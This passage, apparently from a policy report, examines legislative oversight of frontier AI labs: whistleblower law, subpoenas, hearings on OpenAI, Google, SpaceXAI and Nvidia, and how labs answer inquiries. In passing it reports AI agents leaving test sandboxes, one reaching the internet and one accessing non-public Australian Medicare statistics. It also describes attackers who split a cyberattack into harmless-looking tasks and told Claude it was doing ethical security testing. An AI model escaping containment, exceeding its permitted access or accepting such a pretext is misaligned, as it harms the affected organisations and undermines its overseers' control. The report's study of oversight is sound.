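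SB 53 protects covered employees who report concerns if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken SB 53 itself, for instance by ignoring the safety framework it published under the law. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers.

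Korbak could try to invoke SB 53, because he worked on safety and says he raised his concerns inside the company. He would have to show that he reasonably feared a catastrophe and that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. Through such a lawsuit, a court could obtain the evidence that twenty members of Congress could only request. It is unclear whether any of the three has sued.

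An older provision, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects employees of every kind who give information to a public body that is "conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". An official congressional investigation arguably qualifies, so a committee that opens one may extend legal protection to people who cooperate with it. A letter from individual members less clearly qualifies. In either case, the employee must reasonably believe that the information reveals a violation of the law, so the provision may not protect someone who reports a rushed test, which is often legal.

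Federal law protects some disclosures to Congress, depending on the employer. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of publicly traded companies who tell a member or committee of Congress about suspected fraud on shareholders. That may help employees at Google or Meta, but it does little for those at labs that are not publicly traded. Federal contracting law goes beyond fraud and protects contractors' employees who tell a member of Congress or a committee's staff about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several frontier labs have sold services to the government, so their employees may have this protection, although a court might require a link between the danger and the contract.

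Outside these exceptions, a confidentiality agreement still applies. Federal law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would remove much of this uncertainty. It would protect workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. It covers current and former employees as well as independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. Anyone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and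 double back pay. The bill would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration.

The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, records that 22 groups sent a letter of support to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

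Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, might weaken California's existing protections for employees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that this bipartisan House bill on the most capable models would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. It is unclear whether SB 53's employment provisions would survive. The bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it to override only less stringent state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

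### An engineer who thinks the tests are too short

Suppose an engineer at a privately owned lab in California tests new models for dangerous hacking capabilities. Her managers have cut the testing period from six weeks to two, and she believes the model could escape its test environment. She signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement when she joined. The table compares four people she might tell.

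| Whom she tells | What might protect her | What the listener can do |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | SB 53 and the company's own policy | Restore the longer test, or ignore her |
| The California attorney general's office | SB 53 | Issue subpoenas and sue |
| A Senate office | Federal contracting law, if the lab is a contractor; company policy, if it allows contact with Congress | Put a specific question to the lab, or pass the matter to a committee |
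| An outside researcher | Probably nothing | Judge whether two weeks is too short |

Her job makes her a covered employee under SB 53, but the law doesn't protect her for reporting a shorter test alone. She needs reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe or to think the lab has broken the law. A violation may be easier to show. If the lab's published SB 53 framework promises six weeks of testing, she can cite that promise and show that the test was shorter. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, she has to argue about how dangerous the model is. The promise also has to be in that framework, not just in a separate document such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

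Telling her manager carries the least confidentiality risk, and doing it by email would give her a dated record that she raised the matter before any punishment. But her manager may be the person who shortened the test. The attorney general's office offers the strongest protection outside the company, and it can compel the lab to answer.

Her protection is harder to assess if she goes to the Senate office. OpenAI's policy would let her contact Congress without telling the company first, but a policy is weaker than a statute, and another lab may have no such rule. SB 53 protects disclosures to a "federal authority", but whether that includes a senator is debatable. She would reduce her risk by describing the problem in general terms and handing over no documents. Even a short description might be enough for the senator to ask the lab how long it tested the model and who approved the change.

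An outside researcher is probably the best judge of whether an employee's safety concern is correct, but talking to one puts the employee at the most risk. Her confidentiality agreement applies in full unless such conversations are part of her job, and Korbak's case suggests that even then she can't be sure they are allowed. She may be freer to tell a Senate aide, but the aide will often need the same researcher's help to understand her concern.

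### What reviews of the labs' policies can tell

Most outside reviews of whistleblowing at AI labs examine the companies' written policies. OpenAI did well by that measure. It came out ahead of Anthropic and xAI in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, then improved its policy in January 2026. Yet it was OpenAI's former safety staff who said in October 2026 that their colleagues were afraid to speak. A review of the policy's text can't show whether the policy failed in practice or OpenAI was right that the dismissals had nothing to do with it.

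A useful audit would record how many employees reported concerns, how long they waited for a reply, whether the lab changed anything, and how many of them had left a year later. Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan asked OpenAI for some of these figures in 2024, apparently without success. The figures should be easier to produce now because SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who reported every month, and inform officers and directors of reports and responses at least every quarter. A committee could ask each lab for the totals from those quarterly updates without learning anyone's name.

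### Deterrence or a hunt for leaks?

OpenAI dismissed two people who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident while a Senate subcommittee was asking about it. The news broke on 1 October, the day OpenAI's answers to Hawley were due. Supporters of congressional oversight can argue that a company will hesitate to punish a critic while legislators are watching, but the dismissals count against a strong version of this claim. If OpenAI's account of the two people's conduct is accurate, the dismissals show only that an inquiry does not stop a company from enforcing its rules. Inquiries may still have deterred other dismissals, but nobody can count the ones that companies considered and decided against.

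A little evidence suggests that attention limited what OpenAI did next. All three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to drop METR. Instead, OpenAI said within days that it remained committed to outside assessors, and METR was among the four it chose in November. Casar and his colleagues may have influenced this, since dropping METR would have confirmed their suspicions. But Altman had also made a public promise in September, and the White House accord called for outside assessment. The researchers also had some reason for their fear. In thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Balesni recalls that in his last week auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had promised them employee-like access.

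The opposing claim is that inquiries make companies hunt for leaks. In this case, an article in The Information about model architecture reportedly triggered OpenAI's suspicion, and Congress does not seem to have asked about that subject beforehand. So there is no direct evidence that legislators prompted the search. They may still have made leaks riskier for the company, because a leaked fact quoted in a congressional letter can lead to a subpoena or a lawsuit as well as an embarrassing headline.

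Investigators also have more reason to seek out insiders when a company tells them little. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, though this is one side's account in a lawsuit. The complaint quotes a warning from current and former employees.

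An inquiry can also give a company a legitimate reason to police private messages. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the Hugging Face incident. An employee who discusses such an incident in disappearing messages may be destroying evidence that the company has to keep. OpenAI does not appear to have cited this reason in public, so it may have played no part in the dismissals. But any lab under such an order would be wise to restrict apps with disappearing messages, and the restriction would also make it easier to find out who has been talking to outsiders.

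Legislators can lower this risk by wording their questions carefully. If a letter repeats a detail that only five people knew, the company can narrow its search for the source to those five. Legislators can get the same facts without identifying anyone by asking how many warnings executives received about monitoring, and on what dates. They could also ask whether the lab inspects personal phones when it investigates a leak, who approves this, and whether the same rules apply to an employee who has contacted Congress.

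## What difference does the power to compel make?

Most of the legislators who questioned the labs in 2024 and 2026 could not force them to answer. If that was the main weakness of their inquiries, companies would be expected to disclose more and change more when legislators can force them to appear. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 can be compared to test this. They range from a British open letter that Google was free to ignore to a subpoena threat by House chairmen against Nvidia's chief executive. The comparison is rough because legislators tend to threaten subpoenas when a scandal is already large, and a large scandal may bring concessions even without a subpoena.

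### An open letter to Google DeepMind

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. The year before, at a summit in Seoul, it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that included explaining whether governments and other outsiders had helped assess a model's risks. Nolan and Kahn pointed out the omission in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025) on 9 April. A week later Google published a short model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. On 28 April it added details of specific tests and mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

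On 29 August, in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed MPs asking them to sign. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names, including members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. No parliamentary committee backed it, so it had no more legal force than a letter from individual members of the US Congress.

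The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish a timetable for future safety reports. They also asked it to name the outside testers of every model and give the dates of their work.

Google met part of this last request at once. It told TIME, which had seen the letter before publication, that the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model. It also admitted that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute only after the release. According to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the company had not answered Fortune's direct questions about the institute in April. So an embarrassing fact that reporters had failed to get came out when 60 parliamentarians were about to complain, although none of them could compel Google to answer. Google still maintained that it was fulfilling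 its commitments, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

Google disclosed somewhat more about its next major model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, the same month as the model, and has sections on external testing. On chemical and biological risks, the testers found that the model might save trained users some time but was of little use to others. However, the report refers to the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)" and does not date their work. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three firms as testers of Gemini 3 in a post about a wider partnership with the UK institute. Google does not appear to have published the timetable that the signatories wanted.

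The letter may have contributed to these fuller reports, but Google had faced criticism in the press since April, and California had adopted SB 53 a month after the letter. That law requires large developers, under threat of penalties, to report how extensively they used outside evaluators in their risk assessments, which is close to what the parliamentarians had asked for.

### OpenAI apologises in Sydney

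The Australian Parliament's joint select committee on AI had more formal authority, because Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and documents. But a summons is probably of little use against an executive who stays abroad. Altman declined to appear before the committee on 6 October 2026. OpenAI instead sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had answered the US senators' letter in 2024.

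On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, during an evaluation. The company learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. OpenAI said the agent had not accessed any personal health records.

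Kwon apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it contacted anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the email. This admission is useful to legislators because it means the Australian government was relying on OpenAI to report its own agents.

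Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify the victims of a breach immediately, even with incomplete information, and keep them up to date. The company was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and monitoring models in real time during training. He said he would support a law that made such reports mandatory.

OpenAI's promise to notify victims is specific enough to check, and the company had already done so once. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is encouraging, but it means the change came before Kwon testified. OpenAI had also apologised in a blog post that week. Albanese's public rebuke is a more likely cause of the change than the committee, since his government was investigating the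 breach and considering new rules.

The hearing did produce a figure that Kwon had not given US senators when they asked about OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety. He said the share used to improve alignment had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage".

OpenAI's promise covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023. Kwon was now talking about the company's total compute, which is presumably much larger, so even a low double-digit share of it could exceed what OpenAI had promised. But he did not say when the share had increased or how low it had been before, so the figure can't show whether OpenAI kept its promise in the years between.

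Anthropic also gave the committee more information than it had given Casar. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government websites and found none. The review Anthropic had described in August covered about 141,000 test runs. The two counts may use different units, but the later search was evidently much wider.

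The committee seems to have got these answers without needing a summons. OpenAI had embarrassed a government that could write new rules for it and wanted AI companies to invest in the country, so Kwon had good reason to be open whatever the committee's powers.

### Sworn testimony in New York

The day before Kwon's appearance, the New York City Council questioned four labs under oath. Key4biz's *New York chiama a testimoniare Anthropic, OpenAI, Google e Meta* explains that the Council can investigate only matters that concern the city, but it can issue subpoenas and ask a state court to enforce them. The Council had seldom used its subpoena power. In August, City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) noted that Menin, the Council's speaker, had issued no subpoenas in eight months.

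Meta agreed to attend in late September. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed only after Menin's office warned them that they could face subpoenas. SpaceXAI, formed when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, had still not agreed when Menin sent it a subpoena, which the New York City Council describes as its first on record against a private actor. According to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, the company replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend.

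Menin then threatened to go to court, and on 16 October SpaceXAI's head of global government affairs, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified by video. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that compulsion matters. The council and the subject had not changed, but the company testified once a court order was likely. SpaceXAI had been willing to accept the bad publicity of missing the first hearing on 5 October.

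The companies attended, but their answers were less impressive. Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know and that neither a 1% nor a 20% chance would be acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The criticism seems harsh, because nobody has a reliable estimate and Dwyer could only have satisfied Menin by making one up. Menin's complaint about indirect answers on legal liability, which Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns* (2026) also describes, was stronger, because a company can explain who it thinks should pay when its model causes a death.

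Another question showed that an oath helps little when the company chooses the witness. Councillors asked Dwyer about the safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed. As Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, she said she had not been involved and did not know whether OpenAI had fired them for sharing information. That may well have been true. To find out why they were dismissed, the Council would have needed someone who took part in the decision, such as a manager or a lawyer. Three of the four company witnesses that day came from policy departments. The fourth was Logan Graham, who runs the team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

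The Council could compare SpaceXAI's testimony with other evidence. Devin Kim, a former employee, told the Council's technology committee that the company had regarded "tasteful nudes" as acceptable output from its chatbot, Grok. Castillo Madrid would not discuss Kim's dismissal. Menin said she had seen Grok produce sexualised images with her own face within seconds, which did not fit the company's account of its focus on safety. Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that she called the testimony unacceptable and not credible.

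Three former lab employees had testified voluntarily at the first hearing. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, possibly leading to human extinction. He told the Council that a "kill switch" for dangerous systems might help for a while but that the labs needed to slow down. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, gave similar warnings by video.

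Coxon's testimony was a judgement about the future that councillors could not check. Press accounts of the hearing mention no new facts from him about particular decisions at Anthropic. His resignation in September may have had more influence. Amodei and Altman endorsed a slower pace within days of it, and the companies already knew his views when he testified in October.

It is hard to find a change in the labs that resulted from the hearings. Menin asked the companies to promise under oath that they would hold back any model that failed a safety test, but it is unclear whether they did. OpenAI was already holding back GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar reason. In mid-October the Council was still considering ten AI bills, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. One would require outside validation of some AI systems before companies deploy them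 in the city. Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026) puts the proposed fine at $25,000 per violation, which is very little for a frontier lab unless there are many violations.

### Nvidia under threat of subpoena

The most forceful recent inquiry concerned Nvidia, which sells the chips on which most labs train their models. US law restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China. In late 2025, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warning him about the risks. Banks held up that letter at a hearing a year later, when senators from both parties doubted that Huang had only recently understood the problem, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

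By then, US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had smuggled Nvidia's chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. House chairmen first asked Huang for a briefing on 4 November 2026. On 12 November they asked him to give a transcribed interview on 1 December, and told him to accept by the evening of 13 November "or a subpoena will be issued" (The Vanguard USA, 2026). They sent a similar letter to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel.

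Both men gave their interviews on the proposed dates. But one of the chairmen, Brian Mast, said on the day he released the letters that Huang had already agreed to testify. The threat may therefore have affected the date and form of Huang's interview more than his willingness to give it. Huang had also just resigned over the affair, though Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after the White House intervened.

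Legislators were unhappy with the testimony. Mast said that Huang's most frequent answers had been "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Members told reporters that Teter contradicted Huang the next day. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) gives an example from Gregory Meeks, the Foreign Affairs Committee's senior Democrat. According to Meeks, Teter said that a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, had once asked Jensen Huang for a job doing government relations for Nvidia in China, which Jensen Huang had not mentioned. Nvidia declined to comment. These are the legislators' accounts, and the committees had not published the transcripts by early December.

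The interviews nevertheless show that a committee, unlike people who send a letter, can question two executives separately, on the record, about the same events and compare their answers. A company's written reply normally goes through one set of lawyers, who remove any contradictions before it is sent. OpenAI's answers about the Hugging Face incident have never been tested this way.

Huang faced more than three hours of questions from the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently. He also listed steps the company had taken in the days before the hearing, such as requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips, and promised to share information with the government. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, said he did not believe "a single word".

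The tracking requirement is a change in business practice, and it addresses the smuggling that legislators had complained about. Nvidia apparently had not imposed it after the letter from Banks and Warren. But much more than the force of the request had changed since then. The Justice Department had also sent Nvidia subpoenas, some of them months earlier. The House chairmen also wanted Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. As in the pre-emption model, the prospect of this law gave Nvidia a reason to adopt its own version first.

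The table applies the five checks to the changes in these cases. It omits the New York hearings because they produced no identifiable changes.

| Change | Timing | Specificity | Cost | Persistence | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google names its outside testers, August 2025 | Passes: on publication of the letter | Passes | Low | Partly: it named them again in December, but not in its November report | Unclear: TIME was asking questions too |
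| Google publishes a fuller safety report, November 2025 | Passes | Partly: no names or dates | Low | Unclear | Unclear: press criticism and SB 53 |
| OpenAI promises to notify victims at once | Fails for the hearing: already in use the week before | Passes | Low | Too early to tell | Fails: the government's anger is enough |
| Nvidia requires tracking software | Passes | Passes | Moderate | Too early to tell | Unclear: the Justice Department and a pending bill |

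Across the four cases, stronger powers clearly improved attendance but did much less to improve the answers. Google and Kwon disclosed more without a subpoena than the lab executives did under oath in New York. The accusations Google and Kwon were responding to were precise and concerned past events, while Menin asked the companies about possible future catastrophes. A committee with both a subpoena and precise questions might do better than any of these bodies, but no frontier lab has yet faced that combination in Congress.

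### The Congress that convenes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so from 3 January 2027 they will chair the committees and control their subpoena power. Hawley will lose the chairmanship he used to demand OpenAI's records, and his investigation will need Democratic support to keep its legal force.

Members of Congress have said little about what they will ask the labs. Casar wants the chief executives of AI companies to testify under oath, according to Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which is not a committee, so he will have to persuade a committee chair to call them. Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to "plant new forests" for the paper, but did not say what the subpoenas would demand.

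In the most concrete request, Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* in the National Law Review. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants to require incident reports and independent pre-release audits, but through legislation rather than an inquiry.

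The next Congress may give other subjects priority over the labs' safety practices. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects members' statements up to 1 December, and most concern Nvidia or Google. Even the statements on Google are mainly about its products. In one letter, Casar and 36 colleagues objected to what they described as a plan to cut off Google Search for schools that disable AI for students, and asked about the company's safeguards for student data. Delia Ramirez, who asked OpenAI for a briefing in July, hopes to chair a homeland security subcommittee, but the investigations she has announced concern immigration enforcement and its contractors.

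Congress could use a subpoena to obtain some of what OpenAI and Anthropic withheld in 2026, such as the logs, the record of how OpenAI classified its models, and the messages in which managers decided to let the July tests continue. Arnold & Porter's *Lawyer Up* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that Democrats may repeat requests they made while in the minority, this time with subpoena authority. No member seems to have announced plans to do so for the August letters to the labs.

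A subpoena can compel documents and testimony, but not a change in practice. It is a poor substitute even for the 48-hour rule, because only a statute can create a lasting duty to report future incidents. President Trump can veto such a bill until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The labs may therefore expect more questions from this Congress but no law, which would give them less reason to offer costly measures in advance. Documents that a committee publishes may be more useful to California's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI and can ask a court to order changes that Congress can only request.

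## How do labs manage inquiries, and can an inquiry make them less open?

Even with a subpoena, legislators can obtain only the records that a company has made and kept. A lab that expects questions from Congress may investigate its own conduct more carefully, but it may also put less in writing. The lab can also use the inquiry to tell legislators which rules it would prefer.

### From request to reply

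Frontier labs don't seem to publish their procedures for handling Congress, so the best guide is the advice law firms give companies in general. For example, a House committee might ask a lab for its records of every test in which an agent left its sandbox.

The lab first assembles a team. Baker Botts' *Investigations Toolkit* (2025) recommends one that includes lawyers, government-relations staff and communications staff. The lawyers should lead it and receive every message, which helps the company claim attorney-client privilege later. According to Holtzman Vogel's *Before the Letter Arrives*, letting these groups work separately is a common mistake. If they do, a press statement may contradict what the lawyers tell the committee.

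The lawyers then order staff to keep relevant records. *Advice For Responding To Minority Preservation Letters* (Cooke, Sokolove and Schenk, 2026) explains that this duty usually begins when an investigation is pending or reasonably foreseeable. Congress maintains that even an inquiry by the minority party triggers it. At the imagined lab, the order would cover the agents' logs and the test team's messages, possibly including those on personal phones.

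Engineers search the logs and decide which events count as leaving the sandbox. Baker Botts warns that an early factual mistake can become the focus of the investigation. Lawyers therefore have a good reason to hold back an incident count until the engineers trust it, which may partly explain why neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave Greg Casar one.

Next, the lawyers pick out documents that contain legal advice. Congress claims it can demand these too, but King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* (2026) reports that committees routinely honour attorney-client privilege or accept other material instead. In July 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington repeated the Supreme Court's remark that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep this privilege, though it did not have to decide the point. The privilege protects a conversation with a lawyer but not the facts discussed in it, so the lab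 could not shield its agents' logs by emailing them to its lawyers.

Trade secrets are harder to protect. According to Covington's *Congress's Sweeping Power to Conduct Investigations* (2023), Congress offers no protective orders and no binding promise of confidentiality, so a committee may publish whatever it receives, or someone may leak it. This makes it easier to understand why labs were reluctant to share logs even with committee staff in 2026. Labs could compromise by letting staff read the logs under supervision without taking copies.

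Finally, the lab negotiates the scope, which Corporate Compliance Insights advises companies to keep as narrow as possible. The lab might offer a briefing, a summary of one year's tests and a few sample logs. The committee may be glad to accept, because it has few people who could read millions of pages of logs. But only the lab knows what is in the records, so it can steer the committee towards the least embarrassing ones.

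### A reason to write less down

The House antitrust subcommittee spent more than a year investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google and gathered more than 1.3 million documents, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. At a hearing in 2020, members confronted Mark Zuckerberg with emails showing that Facebook had bought Instagram to neutralise a competitor. Executives at other companies could see that lawmakers might question them on camera about a frank email years after it was written.

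An AI safety engineer has the same problem. Say she thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that an agent will escape during next week's test. If she emails this estimate to thirty colleagues, one of them may know how to prevent it. But if the agent does escape, the email will show that the company knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might tell her to phone her manager instead, send her assessment only to the legal department, or write "low risk" without a number. Any of these would protect the company, but fewer people could then correct her estimate or act on it.

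No study appears to have measured whether AI labs write fewer risk assessments after an inquiry or show them to fewer people, so the claim that inquiries make labs less open is still only an argument. The law firms' advice is weak evidence for it, because they mostly tell companies to label and route documents carefully, not to stop producing them. The dismissals at OpenAI don't support it either, since the company reportedly objected to researchers' use of disappearing messages.

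Lawsuits also give labs a stronger reason than Congress does to route safety work through lawyers, because courts honor attorney-client privilege more reliably than committees do. A lab that sends its risk assessments to counsel is therefore more likely to be preparing for a plaintiff or an attorney general than for a House committee. An inquiry can still add to the incentive, because what a committee publishes may end up in court.

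Retention duties limit a company's ability to discard records. Baker Botts warns that failing to preserve documents may itself become the focus of an investigation, even if the company had no legal duty to keep them. But retention duties don't require anyone to write an assessment in the first place.

Reporting laws create records. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it argued that without such requirements, competition could push labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong, so they would not include an engineer's worry about what might go wrong next week.

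A lab's own need for written assessments may do more to preserve them than any law. OpenAI staff had written down the assumptions behind their safety case, so when the company's agent reached the internet in September, they could tell that the case had failed. A lab that stopped recording such assumptions would run its tests less well, even if it reduced its exposure to Congress.

### Anthropic's witness

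Voluntary disclosure carries a similar risk, because it can prompt an inquiry. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Thirteen days later, three Republican chairs on the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Dario Amodei to testify at a joint subcommittee hearing on 17 December.

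The House Homeland Security Committee's letter named Amodei, but its press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), referred only to "representatives from each company". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025) reported that the committee had also requested the heads of Google Cloud and Quantum Xchange, a small security firm. Only Quantum Xchange sent its chief executive. Google sent a vice president for security, and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the red-team leader who later testified in New York.

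Graham was probably the better witness on the attack itself. In the official transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), Representative Seth Magaziner asked why Anthropic took about two weeks to detect it. Graham explained under oath that the attackers had disguised the origin of their traffic, split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing ethical security testing. Magaziner also asked how Anthropic could detect such attacks faster. Graham's written statement described new detection tools, but he gave Magaziner no target for how quickly Anthropic should detect an attack.

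Graham said he was not the right expert on other subjects, such as immigration and how the Department of Homeland Security works. A committee should welcome a technical witness when it wants to understand an attack, but to get a promise about the company's conduct, it needs someone with the authority to make one.

In his opening statement, Graham also recommended government testing of models, better sharing of threat intelligence, and industry investment in tools for cyber defenders. Separately, he argued for keeping advanced chips from China. After the hearing, Representative James Walkinshaw sent him a written question about safety in the age of quantum computing. Graham again made three recommendations, but he replaced industry investment with chip export controls, so all three were now for the government to carry out. The recommendations may be good ideas, but export controls also hold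 back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Anthropic also made its case on China elsewhere in Congress. Chhabra testified for the company to a Senate subcommittee two weeks before Graham's appearance (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). In 2026, Graham helped lead a closed briefing for House members. One attendee told CyberScoop that members of both parties were focused on preserving America's lead in computing power, which Anthropic and many others had been arguing for.

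Other labs could draw mixed lessons about disclosure from the hearing. Andy Ogles, who presided, thanked Anthropic for its report, and the company got to present its proposals. But Magaziner could ask about the two-week delay only because Anthropic had reported the attack. A lab that had never noticed a similar campaign would not have had to explain a delay. Legislators could make this fairer by asking every lab the same question about detection times.

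### Calls for regulation

The best-known example of a lab asking for regulation is Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety standards. In March 2025, OpenAI instead proposed collaborating with the government in return for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Two months later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind, since Chinese competition had grown and a new administration opposed such rules. But the earlier proposal had also put no burden on OpenAI, because Congress was not close to passing it.

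OpenAI asked for binding rules again on 9 September 2026, the date of Josh Hawley's letter about the Hugging Face incident. Business Standard reported both. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". The company wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting.

OpenAI's proposal was more likely a response to legislation senators were already drafting than to Hawley's letter, because a company can hardly work out a position on national law in a day. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that people in Washington saw a bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. OpenAI had an interest in speaking up while it could still influence the text. The timing also meant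 that readers of Hawley's accusations learned of OpenAI's proposals at the same time.

OpenAI supports national rules but not every state bill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to Massachusetts safety provisions that Anthropic supported, and suggested a requirement closer to one in Illinois.

Anthropic and OpenAI now spend far more on lobbying than they used to. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron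 USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Google still regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

These figures don't show whether the effort succeeded, and a company's filing may name a bill without showing whether the company supported it. They also leave out election spending, which can be much larger. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that generally opposes AI regulation, had raised over $100 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other donors. The fund's first announced target was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's AI safety bill.

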